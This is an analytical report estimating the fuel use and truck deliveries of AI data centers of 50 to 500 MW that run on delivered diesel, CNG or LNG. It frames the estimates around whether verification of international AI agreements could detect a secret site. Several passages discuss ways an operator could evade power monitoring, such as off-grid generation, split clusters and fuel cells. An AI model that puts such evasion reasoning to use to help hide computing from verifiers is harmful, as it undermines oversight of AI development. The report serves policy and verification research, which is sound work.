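# Fuel deliveries by truck and rail for AI data centers without a gas pipeline

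## Why an AI data center would run on delivered fuel, and why it matters for detection

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialised chips for training and running AI models. Most buy their electricity from the public grid. A growing number generate their own, usually by burning natural gas from a pipeline. Off-pipeline generation, which is rarer, means that a site with no gas pipeline connection makes its own electricity from fuel delivered by truck or rail. Several commercial AI data centers, including Oracle's, have run on trucked gas since 2025.

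Developers run AI data centers on delivered fuel because they want power sooner than a utility or a pipeline company can supply it. Researchers who design international agreements on AI want to know whether a country or a company could secretly run a large data center. A site with neither a power line nor a gas line may be a good candidate for this, depending on how much fuel it needs and who sees the fuel arrive.

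### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the load that counts

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures how much it uses, so a site that draws 100 MW for a whole day uses 2,400 MWh. The fuel burned is proportional to the MWh generated, and the fuel needed per MWh (the heat rate) depends on the generator's efficiency. Sites of 50 to 500 MW, the range of interest here, use 1,200 to 12,000 MWh a day when running constantly at full load.

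AI data centers draw power almost constantly. An office building's demand falls in the evening, but AI chips cost too much to leave idle, and a training run, the long computation that produces a model, can go on day and night for weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this steady draw as the sign by which a utility could identify a computing site in its customer records. The load does fluctuate over fractions of a second. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the load at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to deal with the problem. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, but they average out quickly and barely change how much fuel the site uses in a day.

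People describe a site's size by its chip load, its total load or its generating capacity, and confusing these makes a fuel estimate wrong. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a reference chip, draws 700 watts (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The server around it also needs power for processors, memory and fans, and the building needs more for cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore allows about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s. For 100,000, it gives about 130 MW, nearly twice the 70 MW that the chips alone would draw. The 130 MW figure comes from Nvidia's server data sheet, so it probably excludes the building's cooling.

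Installed generating capacity is larger still, because some units will always be down for repair. The illustrative 1,000 MW data center in Holbrook et al. has 1,200 MW of generators.

The margin can be far wider in permits. Holbrook and colleagues describe a Texas campus, Nexus Hubbard, with a gas contract large enough to run about 750 MW of engines and a pending air permit for 5,230 MW. Estimating its fuel use from the permit would give a figure about seven times too high. The right basis for the estimate is the average load of the whole site.

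Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per H100, and Scher and Thiergart use about 1.3, so a 50 MW site corresponds to roughly 40,000 to 50,000 H100s and a 500 MW site to ten times as many. Newer chips do more work per watt, improving by about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart, so a fixed amount of computing needs less fuel each year.

### Why the fuel would come by road

A grid connection in the United States can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), because planners must first study which lines and transformers the new load would require. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing costs about $5 billion. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the research firm Cleanview, puts the yearly revenue of an AI data center at $10 to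 $12 billion per gigawatt, enough to cover the cost of the plant in about half a year. Holbrook and colleagues think the yearly revenue can be closer to $100 billion. Even at the lower figure, a developer can accept an inefficient plant if it starts running a year earlier.

Many developers have drawn that conclusion. Most published counts cover generation "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's meter, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 such data centers in the United States, with about 90 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity and only about 2 GW running. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the count had passed 100 plants and 100 GW by October. A month later Newsroom America gave Cleanview's figures as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction.

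Other trackers report higher totals for announced plants. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 GW of gas capacity in development for US data centers in August 2026. The research firm BloombergNEF found 165 GW in November, which EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) describes as a sign of potential scale, not a forecast. Far fewer sites depend on their own plant. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge counted only 12 projects, about 10.6 GW, with on-site power as the main supply, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*.

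Nearly all of this capacity runs on pipeline gas or is planned to. Five states hold 83 percent of the capacity in Thomas's mid-2026 study, and the leading ones are close to major gas fields. But pipelines run late too. The one meant for Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico with a planned 2.45 GW plant, was due in August 2026. It still had no approved route by then, and Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027. Specialist firms fill such gaps by trucking compressed gas to a site until the permanent line is ready, a service the industry calls a virtual pipeline.

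Commercial operators mostly use trucked gas as a temporary supply. An operator with something to hide would have to rely on it for as long as the site ran, which is harder, so the commercial cases are only partly relevant.

The three main options are diesel, compressed natural gas (CNG) and liquefied natural gas (LNG). Diesel is a liquid that can be carried in ordinary road tankers and stored in plain tanks. Data centers already keep it for emergencies. When the gas turbines at an off-grid site in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel, and Axios reports that residents complained of burning lungs and noise. CNG travels at high pressure in cylinders on a trailer. LNG is natural gas cooled to a liquid at about minus 162 °C, and it travels in insulated tanks.

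### What energy monitoring can and cannot find

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the most dangerous AI development. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power outside a monitored facility. Such a rule would achieve little if a party could keep a secret data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the absence of hidden data centers among the things verification has to establish.

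Electricity use is an obvious clue. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found power monitoring in five of them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list it among ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage, or measure grid activity with its own devices, and then estimate a site's computing from the energy that reaches it. They expect the method to catch only large violations, and note that a country could evade it by masking the consumption or putting the data center inside a power plant.

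Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines that feed it are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible in satellite images too. Inspectors could then visit every place with unusually high demand, including aluminum smelters, to check that nobody had converted it into a data center. For one country checking on another, Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful at 10,000 H100s and above, and give it no role below 1,000. All of this assumes that the power arrives over transmission lines.

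Scher and Thiergart doubt that power is much of a clue, for two reasons. First, a state could split a training run among many clusters of 5,000 chips, each drawing some 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. This is a good argument about small sites, but it doesn't apply to a 50 MW site. Second, a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts in secret, given that navies already run reactors with tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electrical output. This argument does apply to larger sites, but a naval reactor runs for years on one load of fuel, while a gas or diesel plant needs a continual supply, so naval reactors are weak evidence that a state could hide such a plant.

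Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring depends on a cooperative utility, and that an operator at any scale can defeat it by generating electricity off the grid. They are right about utility records, but off-grid generation can still leave a trace, because a generator that burns fuel has to get the fuel from somewhere.

An off-grid AI data center has no utility records or transmission line for analysts to find. If it also has no pipeline connection, it lacks the gas contracts and pipeline applications that Holbrook and colleagues use to tell real projects from speculative ones. However, it then needs a stream of fuel deliveries.

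A data center that runs on delivered fuel still has most of the other features that can reveal it, especially its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, a size at which the cooling equipment looks too large for the building. Their evidence is a single study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, and they assume that nobody is trying to hide. If an operator is trying to hide, they cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes a 50 MW site. A shortage of chips would not rule out a secret site either, because they estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner, enough to fill even a 500 MW site.

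Power measurements have a separate use once inspectors have found a data center and can install a meter there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick out training runs hidden among the ordinary work of answering users.

### Visible, noticed, attributed

"Detection" can mean that a trace is visible, that someone notices it, or that someone attributes it to its cause, and these need not happen together. Suppose delivery vans stop at one house on a quiet street ten times a day. A doorbell camera across the road records every van, so the traffic is visible even if nobody ever plays the recording. A neighbor who remarks that ten vans a day is a lot has noticed the traffic, but has attributed it only after working out that the household sells shoes online. For a data center, attribution means linking the trace to AI computing rather than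 just to some business that uses a lot of fuel.

Months or years can separate these stages. Thomas describes a gas plant at a data center in West Jordan, Utah, that is one of the largest of its kind in operation. It started up with almost no media attention, although nobody was hiding it and satellite images plainly show its engines.

The argument that a secret site can be found through its fuel has four steps: the fuel must arrive, the deliveries are visible, someone will notice them, and someone will attribute them to AI. The first step holds for any site that burns delivered fuel, but not for one with its own reactor or gas well. How likely the other three are to hold depends on the number of trucks, what other traffic uses the same roads, and whether the observer is a neighbor, a fuel supplier or a foreign intelligence agency.

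## How much fuel 50 to 500 megawatts burns in a day

The fuel a site burns in a day depends on how much electricity it uses, how much fuel energy its generators need to make that electricity, and how much energy the fuel contains:

**Daily burn = average load × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ energy content of the fuel**

A lower heat rate means a more efficient machine. American gas traders measure fuel energy in millions of British thermal units (MMBtu), each equal to about 293 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat. A generator that wasted nothing would need 3.412 MMBtu per MWh. Real ones need roughly 6 to 11, and the excess leaves as heat. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, gives the same formula for a single kWh in *How much coal, natural gas, or petroleum is used to generate a kilowatthour of electricity?*

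### A site that averages 100 MW

A site that uses 2,400 MWh a day and runs on gas engines with a heat rate of 8.5 MMBtu per MWh, a typical figure for new machines, burns 2,400 × 8.5 = 20,400 MMBtu a day. A cubic foot of US gas contains 1,036 Btu on average, according to EIA's *Energy conversion calculators*, so the site burns about 19.7 million cubic feet a day.

Diesel use takes fewer steps to calculate because engine makers publish consumption in gallons per hour. Caterpillar's *Cat 3516C Diesel Generator Sets* (2025) lists a large generator, of the kind data centers keep for backup, that burns 113.0 gallons an hour while producing 1,650 kW, or 0.0685 gallons per kWh. A 100 MW site would need 61 of them running and would burn about 164,000 gallons a day.

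The 1,650 kW figure is the engine's continuous rating, the steady output it can sustain indefinitely. Caterpillar rates the same engine at 2,000 kW for standby use, which typically means 200 hours a year. A site that ran on diesel permanently would therefore need about a fifth more engines than a backup plant of the same output, but would burn only 2 or 3 percent more fuel per kWh.

US emission rules raise fuel use slightly. This version of the engine meets the federal emission standard for emergency use only. A version that meets the stricter Tier 4 standard burns 128.8 gallons an hour at 1,825 kW, or 0.0706 gallons per kWh, according to a data sheet in *J Michael Lannan Testimony* (Lannan, 2020). New engines therefore burn about 0.07 gallons per kWh. At that rate, generating 100 MW takes 168,000 gallons a day, or about 21 road tankers of 8,000 gallons each.

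Two outside figures are somewhat higher than 0.07 gallons per kWh. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* puts the 2024 average for oil-burning engines at American power plants at 10.5 MMBtu per MWh. At 137,381 Btu per gallon of diesel, that is 0.077 gallons per kWh, or 184,000 gallons a day at 100 MW. Kelly, in *Refueling Diesel*, uses 0.073 gallons per kWh and gets 873,600 gallons a day for a 500 MW data center. Kelly works for Enchanted Rock, which sells gas generators that compete with diesel ones, and so has a reason to pick a high number, but the total is only 4 percent above the result at 0.07.

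The table below extends the calculation to other loads, using 0.07 gallons per kWh for diesel and 8.5 MMBtu per MWh for gas.

| Average load | 50 MW | 100 MW | 250 MW | 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (MWh) | 1,200 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Diesel (gallons) | 84,000 | 168,000 | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| Diesel (liters) | 318,000 | 636,000 | 1,590,000 | 3,180,000 |
| Diesel (barrels) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
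| Gas (MMBtu) | 10,200 | 20,400 | 51,000 | 102,000 |
| Gas (million cubic feet) | 9.8 | 19.7 | 49.2 | 98.5 |
| Gas as LNG (gallons) | 122,000 | 244,000 | 611,000 | 1,222,000 |
| Gas as LNG (tonnes) | 195 | 390 | 975 | 1,950 |

Each megawatt of average load therefore takes 40 barrels of diesel or 204 MMBtu of gas a day. The site needs about 45 percent more gallons of LNG than diesel because a gallon of LNG holds much less energy, and gas engines' higher efficiency makes up only part of the difference.

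Cubic feet are the least dependable unit here because the energy in a cubic foot of gas varies with its composition. TIAX's *U.S. and Canadian Natural Gas Vehicle Market Analysis* uses an energy content per cubic foot about 6 percent higher than EIA's average when both are calculated on the same basis. Delivery records in MMBtu are preferable when available.

The gas figures agree well with industry assumptions. The Nexus Hubbard contract is for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which Holbrook and colleagues match to about 750 MW of engines. That implies 8.6 MMBtu per MWh. They presumably started from a heat rate themselves, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't confirm either one. The US power industry actually used less gas per kWh, 7.42 cubic feet in 2022 according to EIA, which works out to 17.8 million cubic feet a day at 100 MW. But that average includes large utility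 plants that are more efficient than engines.

The same arithmetic gives the daily fuel use of real sites that run on delivered gas. A food factory in Kano, Nigeria, has ten gas engines with a combined output of 29.5 MW that run on trucked LNG, according to their manufacturer, Jenbacher (2026). At full output they would burn about 6,000 MMBtu a day, or 115 tonnes of LNG. BNN Bloomberg's *Superior Plus shares up more than 10% after signing data centre deal* (2026) describes an American contract for trucked gas to support about 135 MW of generation at a data center. Those generators would burn 27,500 MMBtu a day at full output.

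### Higher and lower heating values

The easiest mistake in this calculation is to mix two measures of a fuel's energy. Burning gas or diesel produces water vapor, which carries heat away. The higher heating value (HHV) includes that heat, while the lower heating value (LHV) excludes it.

The Biomass Energy Data Book's *Lower and Higher Heating Values of Gas, Liquid and Solid Fuels* (2011) explains that the HHV assumes the combustion products have cooled to 25 °C, so the water vapor has condensed and released its heat. Engines never recover that heat because their exhaust is too hot; it leaves the Caterpillar engine at about 370 °C. Engine makers therefore quote efficiency on the LHV, which also makes their machines appear more efficient. Gas sellers in the United States bill on the HHV, and EIA uses it for the heat contents in *British Thermal Unit Conversion Factors*.

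The difference is larger for gas than for diesel because gas contains more hydrogen, which burns to water. The HHV is 8 percent above the LHV for diesel, 11 percent for CNG and 12 percent for LNG, according to values in *Fuel Properties Comparison*, a table from the US Department of Energy's Alternative Fuels Data Center.

Mistaking a lower heating value (LHV) figure for a higher heating value (HHV) one usually makes a site's fuel use look lower than it is. Jenbacher's J624, for example, is an engine of about 4.5 MW that several AI campuses have chosen or could choose. Jenbacher lists its efficiency as 46.3 percent and its heat rate as 7,775 kilojoules per kWh, or 7.37 MMBtu per MWh. The sheet does not state which heating value these figures use, but GE's *Jenbacher J624*, an older sheet for the same engine, gives nearly the same efficiency and labels it LHV. An analyst who missed this would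 calculate that a 100 MW site needs 17,700 MMBtu a day. The HHV heat rate is 8.2 MMBtu per MWh, so the site buys 19,700 MMBtu a day. At 500 MW the error is about 10,000 MMBtu a day, as much gas as a 50 MW site burns.

Mixing heating values can also overstate the fuel needed. TIAX gives the energy content of LNG as 74,720 Btu per gallon on a lower heating value (LHV) basis. Dividing the table's 20,400 MMBtu by that figure gives 273,000 gallons, which is 12 percent too many because the table uses the higher heating value (HHV). On that basis, a gallon holds about 83,500 Btu and the correct volume is 244,000 gallons.

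Some data sheets use both conventions. Bloom Energy's *Energy Server* (2026), a fuel cell data sheet, lists an efficiency of 53 to 65 percent on the LHV and a heat rate of 5.8 to 7.1 MMBtu per MWh on the HHV. Both are correct, but converting the 65 percent into a heat rate gives 5.2 MMBtu per MWh, which appears to contradict the listed 5.8. Diesel estimates avoid this problem if they start from gallons per hour.

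### Fuel use by type of generator

With every figure on the HHV, the generators that an AI data center might use compare as follows.

| Generator | Heat rate (MMBtu per MWh) | Daily burn at 100 MW (MMBtu) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cell | 5.8–7.1 | 13,900–17,100 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 7.0–7.5 | 16,800–18,100 |
| Gas engine | 8.2–8.9 | 19,700–21,400 |
| Diesel engine | 9.4–10.5 | 22,600–25,200 |
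| Small gas turbine | 9.8–11.0 | 23,500–26,400 |

A gas turbine is a jet engine, or a similar machine, that drives a generator. Small turbines are quick to install but waste a lot of heat. Solar Turbines' 16.5 MW *Titan 130* has a heat rate of 9.63, and its 23.1 MW *Titan 250* has a heat rate of 8.78. The manufacturer doesn't state which heating value it used, but turbine makers normally use the LHV. On that assumption, the heat rates are about 10.7 and 9.8 on the HHV, close to the average of 11.0 that EIA reports for gas turbines at US power plants.

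A combined-cycle plant uses a turbine's exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. According to EIA, these plants use an average of 7.5 million Btu of fuel per megawatt-hour, and the newest typically need less than 7.0. That is about a third less fuel than a small turbine uses. Few off-pipeline sites could use one, though. The large turbines in the most efficient plants produce roughly 400 MW each, so a 500 MW site that relied on one would lose most of its power whenever the turbine stopped. Holbrook and colleagues also report that turbine makers are sold out until after 2030.

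Gas engines are the usual choice. Jenbacher's J624 needs about 8.2 million Btu of fuel per megawatt-hour, the smaller J620 needs about 8.5, and the average US power plant engine needs 8.9. The EIA average was 9.4 in 2014, so a decade of new engines has cut fuel use per megawatt-hour by about 5 percent. Nothing suggests that better engines will soon make a large site much easier to supply.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it, and they need the least fuel. Bloom gives a range of figures, probably because the cells lose efficiency as they age. A site with new fuel cells would use about 30 percent less gas than one with engines, and about half as much as one with small turbines. An operator who wanted as few deliveries as possible would therefore choose fuel cells, but would have trouble buying them discreetly because nearly all orders go to one supplier.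 Holbrook and colleagues count 3.8 GW of data center fuel cell orders for Bloom and 0.03 GW for the next supplier.

Commercial developers put speed first, and Holbrook and colleagues think speed is worth even 30 percent lower efficiency. The fuel use of commercial sites is therefore a poor guide to the minimum a hidden site would need.

Turbines can also burn diesel, but they use more of it than engines do. The average US turbine running on oil needs 13.1 MMBtu per MWh, according to EIA, which would be 229,000 gallons a day at 100 MW. Engines would need 168,000 gallons for the same output. The difference matters mainly for a site whose turbines switch to diesel when the gas runs out, because a site planning to run on diesel all the time would not choose turbines.

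### From a site's advertised size to its average load

The gap between a site's advertised size and its average load can matter more than the choice of generator.

Holbrook and colleagues list 1,400 MW of computing equipment and more than 500 J624 engines of 4.25 MW each for OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The engines total at least 2,125 MW, about one and a half times the computing load. The extra capacity has to cover cooling, electrical losses and spare engines. If the spares make up 20 percent, as in the illustrative plant Holbrook and colleagues describe, cooling and losses add about 25 percent to the computing load.

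Scaled down to 100 MW of computing equipment, a campus would draw about 126 MW, own about 152 MW of engines, and burn about 25,800 MMBtu a day. Multiplying the usual heat rate by the computing load would instead give 20,400 MMBtu, and using the engine capacity would give 31,000. The 25 percent added for cooling is only a rough inference from one campus. A site in a cool climate with efficient liquid cooling might add 10 percent, and a hot site with older equipment could add more than 30 percent.

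Spare engines burn no fuel while they are off. Holbrook and colleagues use 8,000 running hours a year as an example, which leaves each engine idle about 9 percent of the time. Operators can also keep the spares running and share the load among all the engines, so one failure has little effect. Each engine then runs below full output, where it is slightly less efficient.

Engines burn more fuel per kWh as their load falls. Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2019) lists the efficiency of a 1,600 kW gas engine as 42.3 percent at full load, 41.8 percent at 90 percent load and 40.7 percent at 75 percent load, so the engine uses about 4 percent more fuel per kWh at three-quarters load than at full load. The Caterpillar diesel engine needs 5 or 6 percent more at three-quarters load, 12 percent more at half load and 35 percent more at quarter load. A plant with dozens of engines can avoid such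 low loads, because the operator can switch some engines off and run the rest at higher load. Turbine operators also have to stay within emission limits. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the combustion systems that keep a modern turbine within those limits work only above about half of rated load, or about 35 percent with upgrades.

AI training causes rapid swings in power demand, and running extra engines to cover them burns a little more fuel. Suppose a 100 MW site swings 10 MW above and below its average, and the operator keeps enough engines running for the peaks. The engines then average about 91 percent of full load and, by Cummins' figures, burn about 1 percent more fuel. Batteries can absorb the swings so that the engines run at a steady output. The batteries lose some of the electricity that passes through them, but they carry only the swings, not the whole load.

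If a training run stops for a long time, such as for repairs, and the chips sit idle, the load and fuel use both drop. A site that averages 80 percent of its peak load burns about 80 percent of the fuel it would burn running constantly at peak.

### The range for a given load

Diesel engines at a site that actually averages 100 MW burn between 160,000 and 190,000 gallons a day. The low end applies to a new engine at full load, and the high end to both the average engine at American power plants and a new Tier 4 engine at half load. The starting figure of 168,000 gallons is toward the low end, as expected for new equipment.

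The range for gas is much wider, from 14,000 to 29,000 MMBtu a day for 100 MW. The low end assumes new fuel cells, and the high end assumes average small turbines burning an extra 10 percent because they run at part load. For gas engines alone, the range is roughly 19,500 to 22,500, so knowing the type of generator removes most of the uncertainty. All of these figures halve at 50 MW and are five times as large at 500 MW.

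The fuel estimate depends most on the assumed average load. The least efficient gas generator burns roughly twice as much fuel as the most efficient, and confusing higher and lower heating values changes the estimate by about 11 percent. Misreading a site's size can matter more than both, changing the estimate by a factor of 1.5 at Shackelford County and about seven at Nexus Hubbard, which has an oversized permit.

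An operator trying to hide can burn less fuel by choosing a more efficient generator, but still has to power the full load. With equipment now on sale, a site averaging 50 MW would burn at least about 7,000 MMBtu of gas a day, or some 130 tonnes of LNG. Even a generator that turned all its fuel into electricity, which is impossible, would need about 4,100 MMBtu a day.

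## How many truckloads that means

The number of loads a site needs each day is its daily fuel use divided by the usable fuel one vehicle delivers. For compressed gas, the usable amount is noticeably less than the trailer holds. On most American highways, the tractor, trailer and fuel together can weigh at most 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), which affects how much of each of the three fuels a truck can carry.

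### What one truck carries

A diesel tanker reaches the 80,000-pound weight limit before it is full. Diesel weighs about 7.1 pounds a gallon, so 8,000 gallons weighs about 57,000 pounds and leaves 23,000 for the truck. In *Fuel Haulers maximum gallons*, a thread on a truckers' forum, MrJoop describes putting 7,500 gallons of diesel in a 9,200-gallon trailer and weighing a little over 78,000 pounds, which left room for perhaps 250 gallons more. The usual planning figure of 8,000 gallons, which Kelly also uses, is therefore slightly high for an ordinary truck. At 7,500 gallons a load, a 100 MW site would need 22 loads a day instead of 21.

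Larger payload figures are usually for gasoline, which is lighter than diesel. *The Fuel and Petrochemical Supply Chains*, from the American refiners' trade association AFPM, estimates that trucks carry more than 200 billion gallons of fuel a year in more than 22 million loads. That averages about 9,000 gallons a load, but most of the fuel is gasoline.

LNG weighs only half as much per gallon, but its tank is much heavier because it has two walls with a vacuum between them to keep the liquid cold. A load of 10,000 gallons weighs about 35,000 pounds, which leaves 45,000 for the tractor and trailer. Two sources support the 10,000-gallon figure. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Survey Shows 34 LNG Production Facilities for Vehicle Fuel* (2012) equates 3 million gallons with about 300 trailer loads, or about 10,000 gallons each. JPT's *LNG Transport Options Widen in North America* describes a Canadian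 trailer combination that carries 18,000 gallons, 70 percent more than a standard trailer, so the standard one must hold about 10,600.

The size of a CNG truckload is harder to estimate because it depends on the volume of the trailer's cylinders and the pressure they can withstand. At the common pressure of 250 bar (about 3,600 pounds per square inch), the gas is roughly half as dense as LNG. Hexagon Agility's *Mobile Pipeline TITAN* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists modules that hold 253,100 to 507,500 cubic feet, or about 260 to 525 MMBtu.

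Weight limits the largest CNG trailers too, mostly because of the cylinders. Hexagon's biggest module weighs 35,100 pounds empty and holds 23,100 pounds of gas, which leaves less than 22,000 pounds for a tractor and chassis. That is tight. Quantum's *For Virtual Pipeline, Mobile and Temporary CNG Stations and Mining* lists a trailer that holds 640,310 cubic feet at 5,000 pounds per square inch, but it weighs 81,879 pounds when full, which is over the limit even without a tractor.

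Lighter cylinders have raised the legal payload. *Mobile Pipeline Transport Solutions*, an older Hexagon brochure, lists a 40-foot container that weighs 33,700 pounds empty and holds 363,148 cubic feet. The current 40-foot model weighs 29,600 pounds and holds 448,200 cubic feet. A 53-foot model that Hexagon designed around the 80,000-pound limit holds 492,000 cubic feet, according to NGVAmerica's *Hexagon to Unveil New TITAN®53 with World’s Largest Composite Cylinder Tanks*. Certarus, which supplied trucked gas to Oracle's Utah site, has bought trailers that hold about 472,000 cubic feet, according to Fleet News Daily's *Quantum Fuel Systems Awarded Substantial Natural Gas Virtual Pipeline Trailer Order Contract* (2022). A large trailer that can use ordinary American roads therefore holds about 490 to 510 MMBtu.

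The site can't use all the gas in a trailer, because gas flows out only while the pressure in the trailer is higher than in the site's pipes. If the operator disconnects a trailer at 25 bar, nearly a tenth of the gas goes back with it. Filling a trailer quickly also heats the gas, so the cylinders can reach their pressure limit with less gas inside. Allowing a tenth for these losses gives a payload of about 450 MMBtu. Energy XPRT's *CNG Delivery Service*, a supplier's listing, offers a similar load of up to 450,000 cubic feet, or 466 MMBtu.

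One load of diesel therefore generates about 114 MWh, one of LNG about 98 MWh, and one of CNG about 53 MWh.

### Loads per day

The table uses payloads of 8,000 gallons of diesel, 10,000 gallons of LNG and 450 MMBtu of CNG, with engines generating the electricity in each case. Each load means two truck passages, one full and one empty.

| Average load | 50 MW | 100 MW | 250 MW | 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
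| Diesel: loads per day | 11 | 21 | 53 | 105 |
| Diesel: delivery interval (minutes) | 137 | 69 | 27 | 14 |
| Diesel: truck passages per day | 21 | 42 | 105 | 210 |
| LNG: loads per day | 12 | 24 | 61 | 122 |
| LNG: delivery interval (minutes) | 118 | 59 | 24 | 12 |
| LNG: truck passages per day | 24 | 49 | 122 | 244 |
| CNG: loads per day | 23 | 45 | 113 | 227 |
| CNG: delivery interval (minutes) | 64 | 32 | 13 | 6 |
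| CNG: truck passages per day | 45 | 91 | 227 | 453 |

These intervals assume that trucks arrive evenly through the day and night. If the supplier or the site works only 14 hours a day, the 105 diesel tankers for a 500 MW site arrive every 8 minutes during those hours.

A 100 MW site could run on about 31 truckloads of CNG a day with new fuel cells, but could need nearly 60 with small gas turbines.

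Larger vehicles also reduce the number of deliveries where the law allows them. The Canadian LNG combination would cut a 100 MW site's deliveries from 24 a day to 14. Its owner, Cryopeak, has already used it to supply a mine and a power plant in Inuvik, in the far north of Canada. Quantum's 5,000-pound-per-square-inch trailer would cut CNG deliveries to about 34 a day, if a tenth of its gas also stayed in the trailer. Estimates for sites outside the United States depend on the local weight limit.

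### The 40-minute estimate

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the study by Holbrook and colleagues, estimates that one large CNG trailer would supply 100 MW for roughly 40 minutes, according to *Oracle moves gas by trucks to keep its AI data centres on* (Stan, 2026). That works out to about 36 loads a day, compared with 45 in the table.

The type of generator probably explains the difference. *为交付算力，甲骨文用卡车运天然气为数据中心供电* (鲍), an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the estimate to Ellie Holbrook and says it concerns Oracle's Project Jupiter. That project is due to run on fuel cells, which need less gas than engines. The Next Web (2026) puts the capacity of the project's planned pipeline at up to 400 million cubic feet a day for 2.5 GW, or 16 million for every 100 MW. At that rate, 100 MW uses 444,000 cubic feet in 40 minutes, almost exactly what a 492,000-cubic-foot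 trailer delivers if a tenth of the gas stays in it.

The estimate doesn't work for engines. The gas contract for the Nexus Hubbard campus that Holbrook and colleagues describe comes to 20 million cubic feet a day for every 100 MW. At that rate, each trailer would have to deliver 556,000 cubic feet to last 40 minutes, which is more than the largest trailers within the usual American weight limit can hold. The same 450 MMBtu trailer lasts about 39 minutes at Project Jupiter's rate and 32 minutes with typical engines.

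The agreement on fuel cells supports the estimate but doesn't prove it, because a pipeline can have more capacity than its customer uses. Still, 36 truckloads a day is a reasonable figure for 100 MW of fuel cells, and 45 is a better figure for engines like those at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, where trucked gas is powering early work.

Even 100 MW is only about 4 percent of Project Jupiter's planned capacity. Fueling all 2.45 GW by truck would take about 880 loads a day, or one every 98 seconds. Trucks could plausibly supply an early phase of the campus, but hardly all of it.

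### Unloading

Diesel is the easiest fuel to unload. The driver connects a hose, and a pump moves the fuel into a storage tank. DMT Magazine describes a fuel depot where two trucks can unload at once at 550 to 600 gallons a minute, which would empty an 8,000-gallon tanker in about 14 minutes. Older equipment can be much slower. The owner quoted in Fuel Oil News' *A Bulk Plant Built for Speed* says unloading a truck took about 40 minutes at a 1920s plant and takes about eight at its replacement.

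Pumping is only part of the stop, since the driver also has to pass security, park, connect the hoses and complete the paperwork. If each diesel truck occupies a bay for 45 minutes, the number of bays in use is:

**Bays in use = loads per day × hours in the bay ÷ 24**

A 500 MW site with 105 loads a day would keep just over three bays busy around the clock. It would need six if all the trucks came within 14 hours, plus one or two more for trucks that arrive at the same time.

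Kelly adds that a data center's backup generators often have their own tanks, so trucks would have to distribute fuel among dozens or hundreds of tanks. This is a serious problem for a site that switches to diesel in an emergency. A plant built to burn diesel permanently could avoid it by piping fuel to the engines from a few central tanks.

An LNG trailer takes longer to unload because the crew has to cool the hoses and transfer the liquid without letting much of it boil. The site stores the LNG in insulated tanks and warms it back into gas before burning it. Assuming each trailer takes 90 minutes, a 100 MW site needs two unloading bays and a 500 MW site needs eight.

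With CNG, the trailer usually serves as the storage tank. The driver parks a full trailer, connects it to equipment that lowers the gas pressure, and drives away with an empty one. The gas cools sharply as it expands, so the site has to heat it to keep valves and pipes from freezing. Sites normally empty several trailers at once. If each takes three hours to empty, a 100 MW site has about six connected at a time and a 500 MW site has 28 or 29.

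Those six trailers are half empty on average. If deliveries stopped and no full trailers were waiting, a 100 MW site would run out of gas in about an hour and a half.

### How many trailers and drivers

A trailer is in use for the whole round trip, so a long trip requires a larger fleet even when the number of daily loads stays the same:

**Trailers needed = loads per day × days per round trip + trailers parked as a buffer**

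The round trip includes filling, driving in both directions, unloading and waiting. If 45 trailers leave the filling station every day and each returns after 0.6 days, about 27 are making the round trip at any moment (45 × 0.6). This calculation uses Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues. *Fuel Distribution System Analysis to Support Emergency Planning for a New Madrid* (Alsukairi and Morton, 2025), an MIT study of how gasoline would reach the central United States after an earthquake, uses the same law to estimate how much fuel a region's trucks can deliver.

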